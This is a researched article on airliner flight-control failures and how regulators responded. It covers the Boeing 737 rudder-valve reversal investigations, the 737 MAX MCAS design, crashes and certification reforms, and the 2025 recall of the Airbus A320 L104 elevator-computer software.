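Such a jam became dangerous when a pilot pushed the right pedal quickly. The inner slide moved to cancel the flow and should have stopped there. But the levers inside the unit could bend or twist slightly, which let the slide travel too far. It then connected the wrong passages, and the fluid drove the rudder left.

Because the rudder and the pedals were linked, the right pedal also pushed back against the pilot's foot. Pushing harder kept the slide out of place, and releasing the pedal let it return. In June 1997 an NTSB specialist tried this in a parked 737 with a deliberately jammed valve, and described the pedal's movement as "unrelenting". A pilot in a real upset would be very unlikely to guess that releasing the pedal was the remedy.

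### Hot fluid in a cold valve

The NTSB set up an independent panel in January 1996 to review its technical work, and the panel recommended testing how temperature affected the valve. In August and October 1996, engineers chilled Flight 427's rudder unit to about -40°F and fed it hydraulic fluid at 170°F. The heat made the outer slide expand against the colder housing, where the gap was as small as 0.00013 inch, and the slide stuck for up to several seconds. A new unit, with wider gaps, worked normally.

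Nobody watching the tests saw the piston reverse, but Boeing's engineers noticed the valve's erratic behavior when they studied the measurements of fluid flow. They ran their own tests with the outer slide deliberately jammed and found that the rudder could move opposite to the command. In November the NTSB compared three units, including a new one and the one from Flight 427. The new unit stalled or reversed when its outer slide was jammed 38 percent of the way toward left rudder, and Flight 427's unit did so at 12 percent.

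The temperatures in the test were far more extreme than any the investigators measured in normal flight. The fluid was up to 180°F hotter than the housing. When they simulated an overheating pump, with a difference of about 100°F, neither unit jammed. In a flight test that December, the fluid and the housing were within about 13°F of each other. The experiment showed that the valve could jam and reverse, but it did not show how this would have happened on Flight 427.

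The test also showed that the valve could jam without leaving marks on the metal, so the unmarked slides from Flight 427 did not prove that its valve had worked. They were evidence against a jam caused by a stray metal chip, because chips left visible marks in other tests.

### The pilots or the valve?

On March 24, 1999, the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the USAir crash was loss of control after the rudder moved as far as the hydraulic pressure could push it against the airflow. The rudder "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command because the outer slide jammed and the inner one traveled too far.

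Boeing had argued there was no evidence of an uncommanded rudder movement. In its account, the wake startled the crew, the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and a pilot may have pressed the left pedal and held it down until impact. Boeing admitted it could not prove this explanation but called it plausible.

The two reconstructions fitted the recorded data about equally well, so the NTSB turned to what the pilots would have felt and done. Just before the rudder moved, the aircraft was already yawing left, which would have prompted a trained pilot to press the right pedal. The voice recorder then picked up the first officer grunting with effort. A normal pedal needs only about 70 pounds of force, but a reversing one would have pushed back. The sky was clear and the horizon visible, and neither pilot remarked on the other's use of the controls. The NTSB found no case of an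 airline pilot reacting to an upset by holding full rudder in the wrong direction until losing control. In the four incidents Boeing cited, the crews briefly used the controls against each other and then recovered.

This is a strong argument against Boeing's explanation but a weaker one for the jam. No pilot was known to have made that kind of error, but nobody had caught a valve reversing in flight either. The NTSB could explain all three upsets by the same fault, which helps its case, though its simulations were loosely constrained. For Flight 427, they fitted the data whether the pilot pushed with 70 pounds of force or 400. The reversal remains the better explanation because it accounts for the grunting and the stiff pedal that the Eastwind captain described.

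The other parties' conclusions mostly matched their interests. Parker Hannifin, which made the valve, found no evidence of a malfunction, while USAir and the pilots' union blamed the rudder system. The FAA, which had approved the design, thought the evidence did not establish any cause. In 2001 the NTSB adopted a revised report on United 585 that attributed that crash to a rudder reversal as well.

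### What changed

The FAA could issue airworthiness directives without settling the argument over whether the fault had caused either crash, because the tests had found an unsafe condition. The main changes were spread over almost nine years.

| Date issued | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1994 | Leak tests of the rudder unit every 750 flight hours, and eventual replacement |
| November 1996 | Further tests of the unit every 250 flight hours |
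| December 1996 | New crew procedures for a sudden yaw or roll and for jammed controls |
| June 1997 | A redesigned valve on every 737 within two years |
| June 1997 | A device to limit rudder movement when full movement is unnecessary, and a better yaw damper, by August 2000 |
| July 1997 | More measurements on flight data recorders |
| November 2002 | A new rudder control system within six years |

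The crew procedures were an interim action, and the FAA did not require airlines to train pilots in them. In 1999, after reports of cracks in the new valve's outer slides, the FAA ordered repeated tests.

In its 1999 report, the NTSB called for a "reliably redundant" rudder system that would not rely on a single valve. It also urged the FAA to convene an independent engineering board to look for other failures, which the board spent 14 months doing. The redesigned system used two main units, each with its own hydraulic supply, and a standby unit that could help overcome a jam in either. The FAA ordered the redesign before Boeing had submitted a final version, and expected the work on existing aircraft to finish in 2008, 17 years after the first crash.

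The FAA originally approved the rudder system on the assumptions that the rudder would not jam and that, if it did, the wing controls could always overcome it. The FAA later called both assumptions flawed. Later 737 models kept the same rudder system, so the FAA approved it again largely under the standards of the 1960s.

### Recording more

The recorder rule dealt with the reason the investigations had taken so long, though it did not make the rudder safer. In February 1995 the NTSB urged the FAA to require, by the end of that year, that every 737 record the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the rudder and other control surfaces. The FAA replied that this would ground many aircraft and cost too much. NTSB staff visited a maintenance facility and concluded that mechanics could add the rudder sensors over four or five nights, without taking aircraft out of service. A year after the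 recommendation, the FAA had not proposed a rule. The NTSB later pointed out that prompt action would have put the missing sensors on the Eastwind aircraft before its upset.

The final rule of July 1997 required existing airliners to record at least 18 measurements, including control inputs and control-surface positions, by August 2001. Airliners built after August 2000 had to record 57, and those built after August 2002 had to record 88.

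With these measurements, investigators of another rudder upset could see when the rudder moved instead of inferring it from the heading. Pedal position alone might still leave some doubt, because a reversing rudder moves the pedals too. The full set of 88 also includes the force pilots apply to the controls, which would show whether a pilot was pressing the pedal or resisting it.

The deadline left a gap of several years. In February 1999 another 737, operated by Metrojet, had an upset in flight. Its next major maintenance check was a month away, but the airline had planned to upgrade the plane's recorder at the following check, in March 2001.

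## The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The NTSB took eight years to explain the first of the 737 rudder crashes. When a new version of the 737, the MAX, crashed in October 2018, the FAA and Boeing took about a week to trace the dive to flight-control software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave wrong readings. The FAA ordered an interim crew procedure, and airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed from the same fault 132 days after the first. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

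### The requirement behind MCAS

A pilot raises an airliner's nose by pulling on the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the horizontal tail. The larger surface in front of them, the horizontal stabilizer, also tilts. Pilots and automatic systems adjust it so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. This is called trimming. If the stabilizer tilts too far the wrong way, it can overpower the elevators.

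The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. FAA rules require the control column to get harder to pull as the angle of attack increases, so that the pilot can feel a stall approaching.

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and farther forward. This changed how the aircraft behaved at high angles of attack. Near a stall and in tight turns, the control column became lighter than the rules allow.

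Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it chose software. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to hold the nose where it was, which is how the rules required the aircraft to behave. An airliner in normal service should never reach the angles of attack at which MCAS acts.

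According to the FAA, MCAS was meant to produce the required control feel, and the MAX is stable without it. Many news reports instead called MCAS an anti-stall system. The distinction mattered later, because engineers can safely switch off a system that the aircraft can do without.

MCAS also weakened an older safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column triggered a switch that interrupted any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. But MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing's software bypassed that switch whenever MCAS was active.

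### How the system grew

The first version of MCAS activated only when sensors measured both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, the extra load that people on board feel in a tight turn. It could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees.

Flight tests then showed that the control column was also too light at low speed, close to a stall. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without unusual g-force, so Boeing removed high g-force as a condition for MCAS to activate. The stabilizer also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS move it farther, up to 2.5 degrees. The program's senior managers approved the redesign on March 30, 2016.

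The angle of attack was now the main trigger for MCAS. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. It did not compare that vane's reading with the other's, so a false high reading could trigger it.

Two other features made a false reading more dangerous. MCAS moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount each time, regardless of the stabilizer's position. It also reset whenever the pilot used the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A pilot who corrected each movement with a short press of the switch therefore allowed MCAS to activate again, and if the corrections were incomplete, the remaining nose-down trim accumulated.

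### What Boeing did not recalculate

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. The rule described in the opening section bars single failures from causing catastrophic conditions but not major ones, so a design that relied on one sensor could pass.

The redesign gave Boeing reason to look at that rating again. In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. The House committee's report lists what it contained:

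- The hazard table still used the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.
- Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the redesign and did not repeat it.
- Engineers had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure but left it out of that analysis, on the basis of "engineering judgment".
- They had deemed repeated unwanted activations no worse than one.
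- They had judged the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other to be extremely improbable, and did not try it in the simulator.

Boeing concluded that none of this broke the certification rules. An FAA review in early 2019 agreed.

The ratings also depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Under FAA guidance, a pilot should recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving without a command, within four seconds. At MCAS's speed, the stabilizer moves about 1.1 degrees in that time and completes the full 2.5 degrees within ten seconds.

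In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about the result. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that he learned of the test only in 2020, and that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene.

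One slow reaction in a simulator shows that a trained test pilot could respond more slowly than assumed, but not how often airline pilots would. Boeing could have run the same test with more crews. Some engineers also came close to predicting the accidents. After a test flight in June 2016, one engineer's only safety concern about the system's behavior was that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

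### What the FAA knew

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 generation to move to the MAX after no more than 16 hours of training, without a simulator. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name internally and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, existing software that also moved the stabilizer.

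An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who checks compliance on the FAA's behalf, accepted the plan. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked in another message whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing and its representatives did not pass such concerns to the FAA, and no regulation specifically required them to.

Boeing disputes that it hid the system. Its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to regulators and customers and described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, to groups that did not work together. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood the system, they would probably have examined it as a novel use of the stabilizer and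 might have noticed that it could overpower the elevators.

At about 8 a.m. on March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS. A little over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

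Better information would not have guaranteed a better decision. FAA managers sided with Boeing over 18 of their own agency's specialists on another MAX issue, the protection of the rudder cables against debris from a broken engine. The committee's staff saw both cases as signs that Boeing had too much influence over its regulator. Their report is partly political, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The international panel, which had no stake in American party politics, also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS.

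### Lion Air 610

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. Mechanics had recently replaced one of its angle-of-attack sensors with a unit that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Investigators could not determine whether the mechanics had properly done the test that would have exposed the error. The false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down. The pilots raised it, and the cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, 13 minutes after takeoff.

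The pilots also had to deal with other effects of the bad sensor, such as unreliable airspeed and altitude readings and a control column that shook to warn of a stall. They had probably never heard of MCAS, since Boeing had removed it from the manual.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They used two cutout switches on the center console to turn off the electric trim motor and reached their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem and handle it with existing procedures. That conclusion was optimistic, since it rested on two flights and everyone on board the second had died.

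### The interim directive

Indonesian investigators shared a preliminary analysis of the flight data with the FAA on November 4. The agency estimated the risk the next day and decided it had to act urgently. On November 7 it issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-23-51, which changed the flight manual but not the aircraft.

The directive listed signs of a false angle-of-attack reading, including stall warnings on one side and disagreement between the pilots' instruments. If the stabilizer moved without a command and any of these signs appeared, pilots were to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft but removed the name from the final text, because it thought that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency and that they needed to stop the stabilizer, whatever was moving it.

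Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. It did not explain how MCAS used the sensor or require any training on it. She added that the cues during a false activation differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so pilots would take longer to recognize it. The pattern of movement supports her argument, since an MCAS command lasted at most about nine seconds, stopped, and returned after the pilot had trimmed against it.

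Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, following many requests for information. On November 27 it met with the American Airlines pilots' union. A Boeing official rejected the claim that MCAS depended on a single point of failure, arguing that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". The union objected that the Lion Air pilots had not known the system was there. Boeing expected to finish new software in about six weeks.

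### The risk analysis of December 2018

On December 3 the FAA completed an analysis of what might happen if Boeing never corrected MCAS. It used the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates future accidents from the likelihood of a fault, the chance that it causes a crash and the number of aircraft exposed. The analysis assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that, with the directive in force, one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), it assumed the other 99 would react successfully within ten seconds.

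The analysis predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The committee's staff put that life at 30 years, or about one crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45 years. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

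The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it was trying to determine how soon the fix was needed. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, said the analysis was meant to help answer that question, according to FlightGlobal. The agency expected new software by July 2019, and few of the 4,800 aircraft had been built.

A rough calculation shows how this could look acceptable. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to one per 9,350 aircraft-years. About 237 MAXs were in service at the time of the first crash, and Boeing was delivering around 30 a month. From the directive to the following July, the fleet would accumulate about 240 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash would be about one in 40.

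That figure depends heavily on the assumption about crews. If one crew in ten failed, and nothing else in the analysis changed, the chance of a crash before July would exceed one in five. If half failed, it would be about 70 percent. The FAA had little evidence that only one crew in 100 would fail. Of the two crews known to have met the fault in flight, one had crashed. The slow response of Boeing's test pilot was further evidence against the assumption, but the committee found no record that Boeing had shared it.

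Boeing's risk analysis agreed with the FAA's, and the company maintained that both had followed the established process. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that cockpit design relies on pilots to do certain things. He did not know the details of the analysis. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials briefed DeFazio, who later recalled them describing the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

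Dickson defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019 by saying that the FAA had not known the root cause at the time. His later written answers weaken this defense, because in them he acknowledged that the agency knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that it had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

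On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa in clear weather with 157 people on board. Soon afterward, one angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to a very high value and the sensor's heater failed, which is consistent with its vane having broken off. MCAS then began to push the nose down.

This crew had the directive, and the pilots turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, but by then the stabilizer had moved a long way and the aircraft was flying too fast. The air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff.

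China grounded its MAXs the next day, and the European regulator followed on March 12. The FAA waited for evidence that the two accidents were related. It grounded the fleet on March 13, after finding a link in satellite tracking data and a part from the wreckage, which showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would arm MCAS. Boeing delivered nearly 150 MAXs in the five months between the crashes, bringing the total to 387.

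At that point, the MAX had averaged roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to industry officials' unofficial estimate in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. That was about 20 times the rate of the previous 737 generation, which had suffered one fatal crash per ten million flights, based on Boeing's data.

Two crashes are a small sample, so the true ratio is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An aircraft as safe as the previous generation would have about a 1 in 200 chance of at least two fatal crashes in its first million flights. If an average flight lasted two hours, MCAS caused a catastrophe about once per million flight hours, a thousand times as often as the standard of one per billion hours allows for a single failure condition.

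The same calculation could not have settled the matter after the Lion Air crash, because an equally safe aircraft would have had almost a one-in-ten chance of at least one crash in a million flights. The case for grounding the MAX in November 2018 depended on what investigators knew about the cause.

### The new requirements

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. On November 20, 2020, it replaced the interim order with Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, which required new software in the flight control computers. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) contains the directive and the agency's replies to about 230 public submissions.

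| | Original MCAS | MCAS under the 2020 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Source of angle of attack | One sensor at a time | Both sensors |
| Sensors disagree | No comparison | If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight and a light warns the crew |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | One activation each time the angle of attack becomes high |
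| Movement | A fixed amount, wherever the stabilizer already was | Stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |
| What the crew must do after a failure | Use the trim or cutout switches in time | Fly with the column; no other urgent action |

Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because sensors on opposite sides of the nose normally give slightly different readings in flight. A smaller limit would shut off MCAS needlessly, and a much larger one could let MCAS act on a false reading.

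The requirement in the last row of the table reverses the original design philosophy. Boeing had counted on the pilots to stop a malfunction, and the 2018 directive gave them instructions for doing so. The 2020 directive requires that an aircraft with a failed MCAS stay controllable even if the crew is slow to diagnose the problem.

The review also found hazards that had played no part in the crashes. A fault in a single circuit of a flight control computer could move the stabilizer and require a quick response from the pilots. Boeing had considered this failure extremely remote, but it could be catastrophic, so the new software makes the two computers check each other's commands. Boeing also found that some of the stabilizer's wiring did not meet the FAA's separation rules, and the directive required airlines to move it.

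Boeing had intended from the start for the MAX to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. But it had mistakenly linked the alert to an optional gauge, so the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen the gauge. The directive also required a working alert on every MAX, and a test of the sensors and a flight without passengers before each aircraft returned to service.

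Pilots had to complete special training that included sessions in a full flight simulator, which Boeing had tried to avoid. The FAA required this training through the airlines' training programs, since the directive covers the aircraft and its flight manual. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had tested the procedures with airline pilots of varied experience.

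### Objections to the fix

Relatives of the people killed on Flight 302, pilots' unions and the union that represents FAA engineers all wanted more. The most common technical objection was that two sensors are not enough, because the software cannot determine which is wrong if they disagree. With three, it could reject the reading that differs from the other two and keep working. The families and the British Airline Pilots Association were among those who asked for a third source.

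The FAA replied that MCAS does not need to keep working. The aircraft can fly and land safely without it, much as a twin-engine airliner can after losing one engine, so it is acceptable to shut MCAS off when the sensors disagree. The agency had also considered the case where one sensor's circuit failed and the other sensor then gave a false reading. MCAS might act once, but the pilots could still control the aircraft with the column.

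This answer is sound for MCAS if the FAA's tests of the aircraft without it were sound. It is less adequate for the pilots' other instruments, because a bad sensor can still give one pilot false airspeed and altitude readings and set off a continuous stall warning, which shakes the control column. Several unions asked for a procedure to stop the shaking by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA declined because the breakers are hard to reach from a pilot's seat and a crew might pull the wrong one in an emergency. It regarded a false stall warning as a distraction that did not affect control of the aircraft.

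The force needed to turn the manual trim wheel was another concern after Flight 302. One commenter wrote that 15 turns moved the stabilizer only one degree, and suggested yearly strength tests for pilots. The FAA had measured the strength of men and women on a mock-up and flown the aircraft with the stabilizer farther out of position than the new MCAS could put it. It found the forces acceptable and expected pilots to need the wheel only rarely.

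Families and others also asked the FAA to remove MCAS and change the shape of the aircraft. The FAA answered that its rules allow automatic systems to supply the required handling, and that it judges the designs manufacturers propose but does not prescribe others. When families asked for the data behind the approval, including the MCAS safety assessment, the FAA cited trade secret law and argued that manufacturers might become reluctant to share information if the agency published it. Foreign regulators reviewed Boeing's data and made their own findings, but other outsiders had to accept the FAA's word on the same sort of analysis that had failed the first time.

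The families and the engineers' union objected that the FAA had let Boeing certify the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design, with exceptions to current rules on crew alerts. The FAA replied that these comments concerned broader reform, not the unsafe condition that the directive addressed. This answer was legally reasonable, since a directive corrects a particular product, but it left the reform of certification to Congress and to slower rulemaking.

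### Did the revision cycle work?

On a favorable reading, the MAX is a strong example of the cycle. Investigators found the cause quickly, and the final directive removed it from every aircraft instead of asking pilots to compensate. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and found further faults before they caused accidents. In the five years after the MAX returned to service, no MAX crashed because of MCAS.

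The less favorable reading is that the cycle failed after the first crash, because its purpose is to prevent a second accident from a known cause. In 1954 the British authorities let the Comet return to service without knowing why it had crashed. In 2018 the FAA and Boeing knew the cause and still allowed another 18 weeks of flights with the same software.

The second reading is closer to the truth about the months between the accidents. An interim action protects passengers only if it does not rely on whatever has just failed. Lion Air's pilots had failed to do what the safety assessment expected of them, and the directive relied on the next crew to do it. The FAA had no good test of the assumption that nearly every crew would cope. Its defenders can point to the successful flight before the accident and to the small risk that the agency's analysis implied for the following months, but both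 arguments depend on that assumption. The response to the A320 upset of October 2025, in which nobody died, was quicker, and a fleet-wide correction came four weeks after the incident.

### Changing the process

Investigators also had to determine whether Boeing and the FAA had broken the certification rules or had followed inadequate ones. Boeing and the FAA concluded that the original MAX complied. The House staff accepted this and argued that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months proved the certification system was flawed.

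The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned analysis on its website, argues, by contrast, that the original MCAS broke several existing rules, including sections 25.1309 and 25.671. Section 25.671 requires an aircraft to survive any single failure in its flight controls without exceptional skill from the pilot, and allows probable failures to have only minor effects. A broken or misaligned vane is a probable failure, and pilots could not counter repeated MCAS commands with the elevators alone.

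The two positions differ mainly over how quickly pilots respond. If crews reliably stop the stabilizer within four seconds, a false reading is manageable and the design may comply, but it does not comply if they often take ten. The rules were adequate on paper, but they let the manufacturer supply the crucial assumption about response time without requiring anyone to test it properly.

Congress addressed this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who works on its behalf, and it cannot delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. The law also directed the agency to require safety assessments of significant changes to existing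 aircraft that assume realistic pilot response times.

The FAA's 2024 revision of section 25.1309 was partly a response to the MAX accidents, though most of it came from work that began long before the MAX. The new guidance on assumptions would have required Boeing to justify the four-second figure. Much would still have depended on whether the FAA's specialists challenged Boeing's judgment.

The 2020 law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 27, 2022, unless they met modern crew-alerting rules. The MAX had partial exceptions from those rules, and Boeing had not yet obtained approval for its smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Days before the deadline, Congress exempted both versions so that all MAX pilots could use similar cockpits.

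In return, Congress required two safety improvements for the whole MAX family: an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Pilots' unions and families had asked for similar changes in 2020, but the FAA judged them unnecessary. Airlines must add the improvements to aircraft already in service within three years of the FAA certifying the MAX 10. At the start of 2026 the FAA had certified neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10, partly because Boeing was redesigning an engine anti-icing system that could overheat. Boeing expected both approvals that year.

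## The 2025 recall of Airbus A320 flight-control software

In November 2025, regulators ordered airlines to remove L104, a version of the Airbus A320's flight-control software, after a single upset in which nobody died. By contrast, they had grounded the 737 MAX after 346 deaths. Airbus had issued L104 to make the aircraft safer, and the remedy was to return to the previous version.

### Five seconds in smooth air

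On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear weather with the autopilot engaged when its nose dropped without a command. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports. The crew diverted to Tampa.

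According to some early accounts, the aircraft fell 14,500 feet in five minutes. A participant in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, assumed that this was a later descent, separate from the upset. The BEA's notice supports that reading, because the upset it describes was short.

Investigators had an intact aircraft to examine. The NTSB sent both recorders to its laboratory, and its staff were present in France when Thales examined the flight computers, which it makes. JetBlue told the FAA that one of the two elevator aileron computers was faulty, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

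### What the elevator aileron computer does

In an A320, the pilot's sidestick and the autopilot send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) handle most pitch and roll control. According to FlyByWire's *Flight Control Panels*, the documentation for an A320 flight simulator, ELAC 1 normally moves the ailerons, the hinged panels on the wings that roll the aircraft. ELAC 2, the one named in JetBlue's report, moves the elevators and the stabilizer.

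The computers also limit what pilots can do. They normally stop a pilot from pulling the nose up so far that the wings stall. After some system failures, the aircraft switches to a mode called alternate law, in which most of these limits no longer apply.

The ELAC moves the elevators itself, so a wrong number in its memory can change the aircraft's movement. Computers store numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip a bit. Engineers call this a single event upset. If a computer stores the number 2 in eight bits, flipping the first bit turns it into 130.

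In EASA's worst case, the elevator would move violently enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. Airbus's engineers had long designed against this. The company's first digital flight controls, on the A310 of the early 1980s, had to make uncontrolled movement of a control surface extremely improbable, according to Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) in *The Avionics Handbook*.

### A safety improvement that added a fault

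The ELAC's software had been revised before. In 2016, for example, the FAA required airlines to install version L97+, which was better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors, according to the rule published by the US Department of Transportation.

No regulator required L104. Airbus developed it under a voluntary program for improvements beyond what the rules demand, and based them partly on lessons from aircraft in service. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), a catalog for airlines, lists its main functions:

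- In alternate law, it limited how far a pilot could raise the nose, which delayed a stall if the pilot kept pulling back.
- If both yaw dampers failed, or both of the computers that run them, it kept the protections that earlier versions switched off.

The catalog also lists an extra check for abnormally low speed at liftoff. *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, an article in Airbus' safety magazine, encouraged airlines to install such improvements, noting that the software was free and that installing it kept aircraft on the ground only briefly.

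Fixes had introduced new faults before. The redesigned rudder valve for the 737 developed cracks, but mechanics could find them by testing the part. The flaw in L104 was in every copy of the software and had no noticeable effect until the wrong data reached the elevators.

### The order of November 28

In the alert *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus told operators to return affected aircraft to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. Mechanics loaded L103+ into the existing computers if both the aircraft and the computers could accept new software directly, and otherwise replaced both computers with units that already contained it. Airbus estimated three hours of labor per aircraft.

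EASA made the instruction legally binding the same day by issuing *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at 23:59 UTC on November 29. After that, an airline could fly an affected aircraft only to a place where mechanics could fix it, on no more than three flights and without passengers.

The FAA issued its own order, also on November 28. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) adopts almost all of EASA's directive. The agency estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft covered in the United States would need the change, at a labor cost of $255 each.

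The recall affected about 6,000 of the more than 11,000 A320-family aircraft in service. The Hungarian airline Wizz Air finished the work on its fleet overnight, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* In Australia, Jetstar cancelled about 90 flights and disrupted travel for more than 15,000 passengers, according to ANSTO's *When solar radiation grounds our planes*.

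Airbus's first list covered only some of the aircraft with L104. It included all the newer A320neo models, but older models only if they had sharklets (tall upturned wingtips) or a particular function that reduces loads on the wing. Airbus did not explain this selection. The danger was structural failure, so the listed aircraft may have had less strength to spare.

### How strong is the evidence for solar radiation?

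Airbus (2025) announced on November 28 that, judging by its analysis of the upset, strong radiation from the Sun could alter data that the flight controls depend on. The alert to operators described a vulnerability to solar flares.

But space-weather records show no unusual solar activity on October 30 or in the week before it, according to Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare*. Belgium's solar data center, SIDC, wrote in *Single event upset* that no burst of solar protons was in progress and that most specialists thought a cosmic ray more likely. Cosmic rays are high-energy particles, mostly from outside the solar system. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, also suggested a cosmic ray, according to The Independent's *Turbulence on New Jersey-bound flight that sent 15 people to hospital* (2025).

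The difference matters for estimating the risk. Large solar storms are occasional, and airlines could in principle ground aircraft during them, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so the only protection against them has to be built into the aircraft.

It may be impossible to prove that any particle was responsible. In a BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, pointed out that neutrons leave no trace. The case for a bit flip therefore rests on Airbus's analysis of how L104 behaves when its data is corrupted.

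Independent engineers wanted to know how a software update could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. Peter Ladkin (2025), a retired professor who works on system safety, raised two possibilities on the mailing list. The hardware sold with L104 might be more sensitive, or L104 might use a stored value that earlier versions did not. Airbus's alert is evidence against the first, because mechanics could fix many of the affected computers by changing only the software. Ladkin also doubted the usual explanation that neutrons cause bit flips at altitude, though he warned that he was relying on his memory of work from decades earlier.

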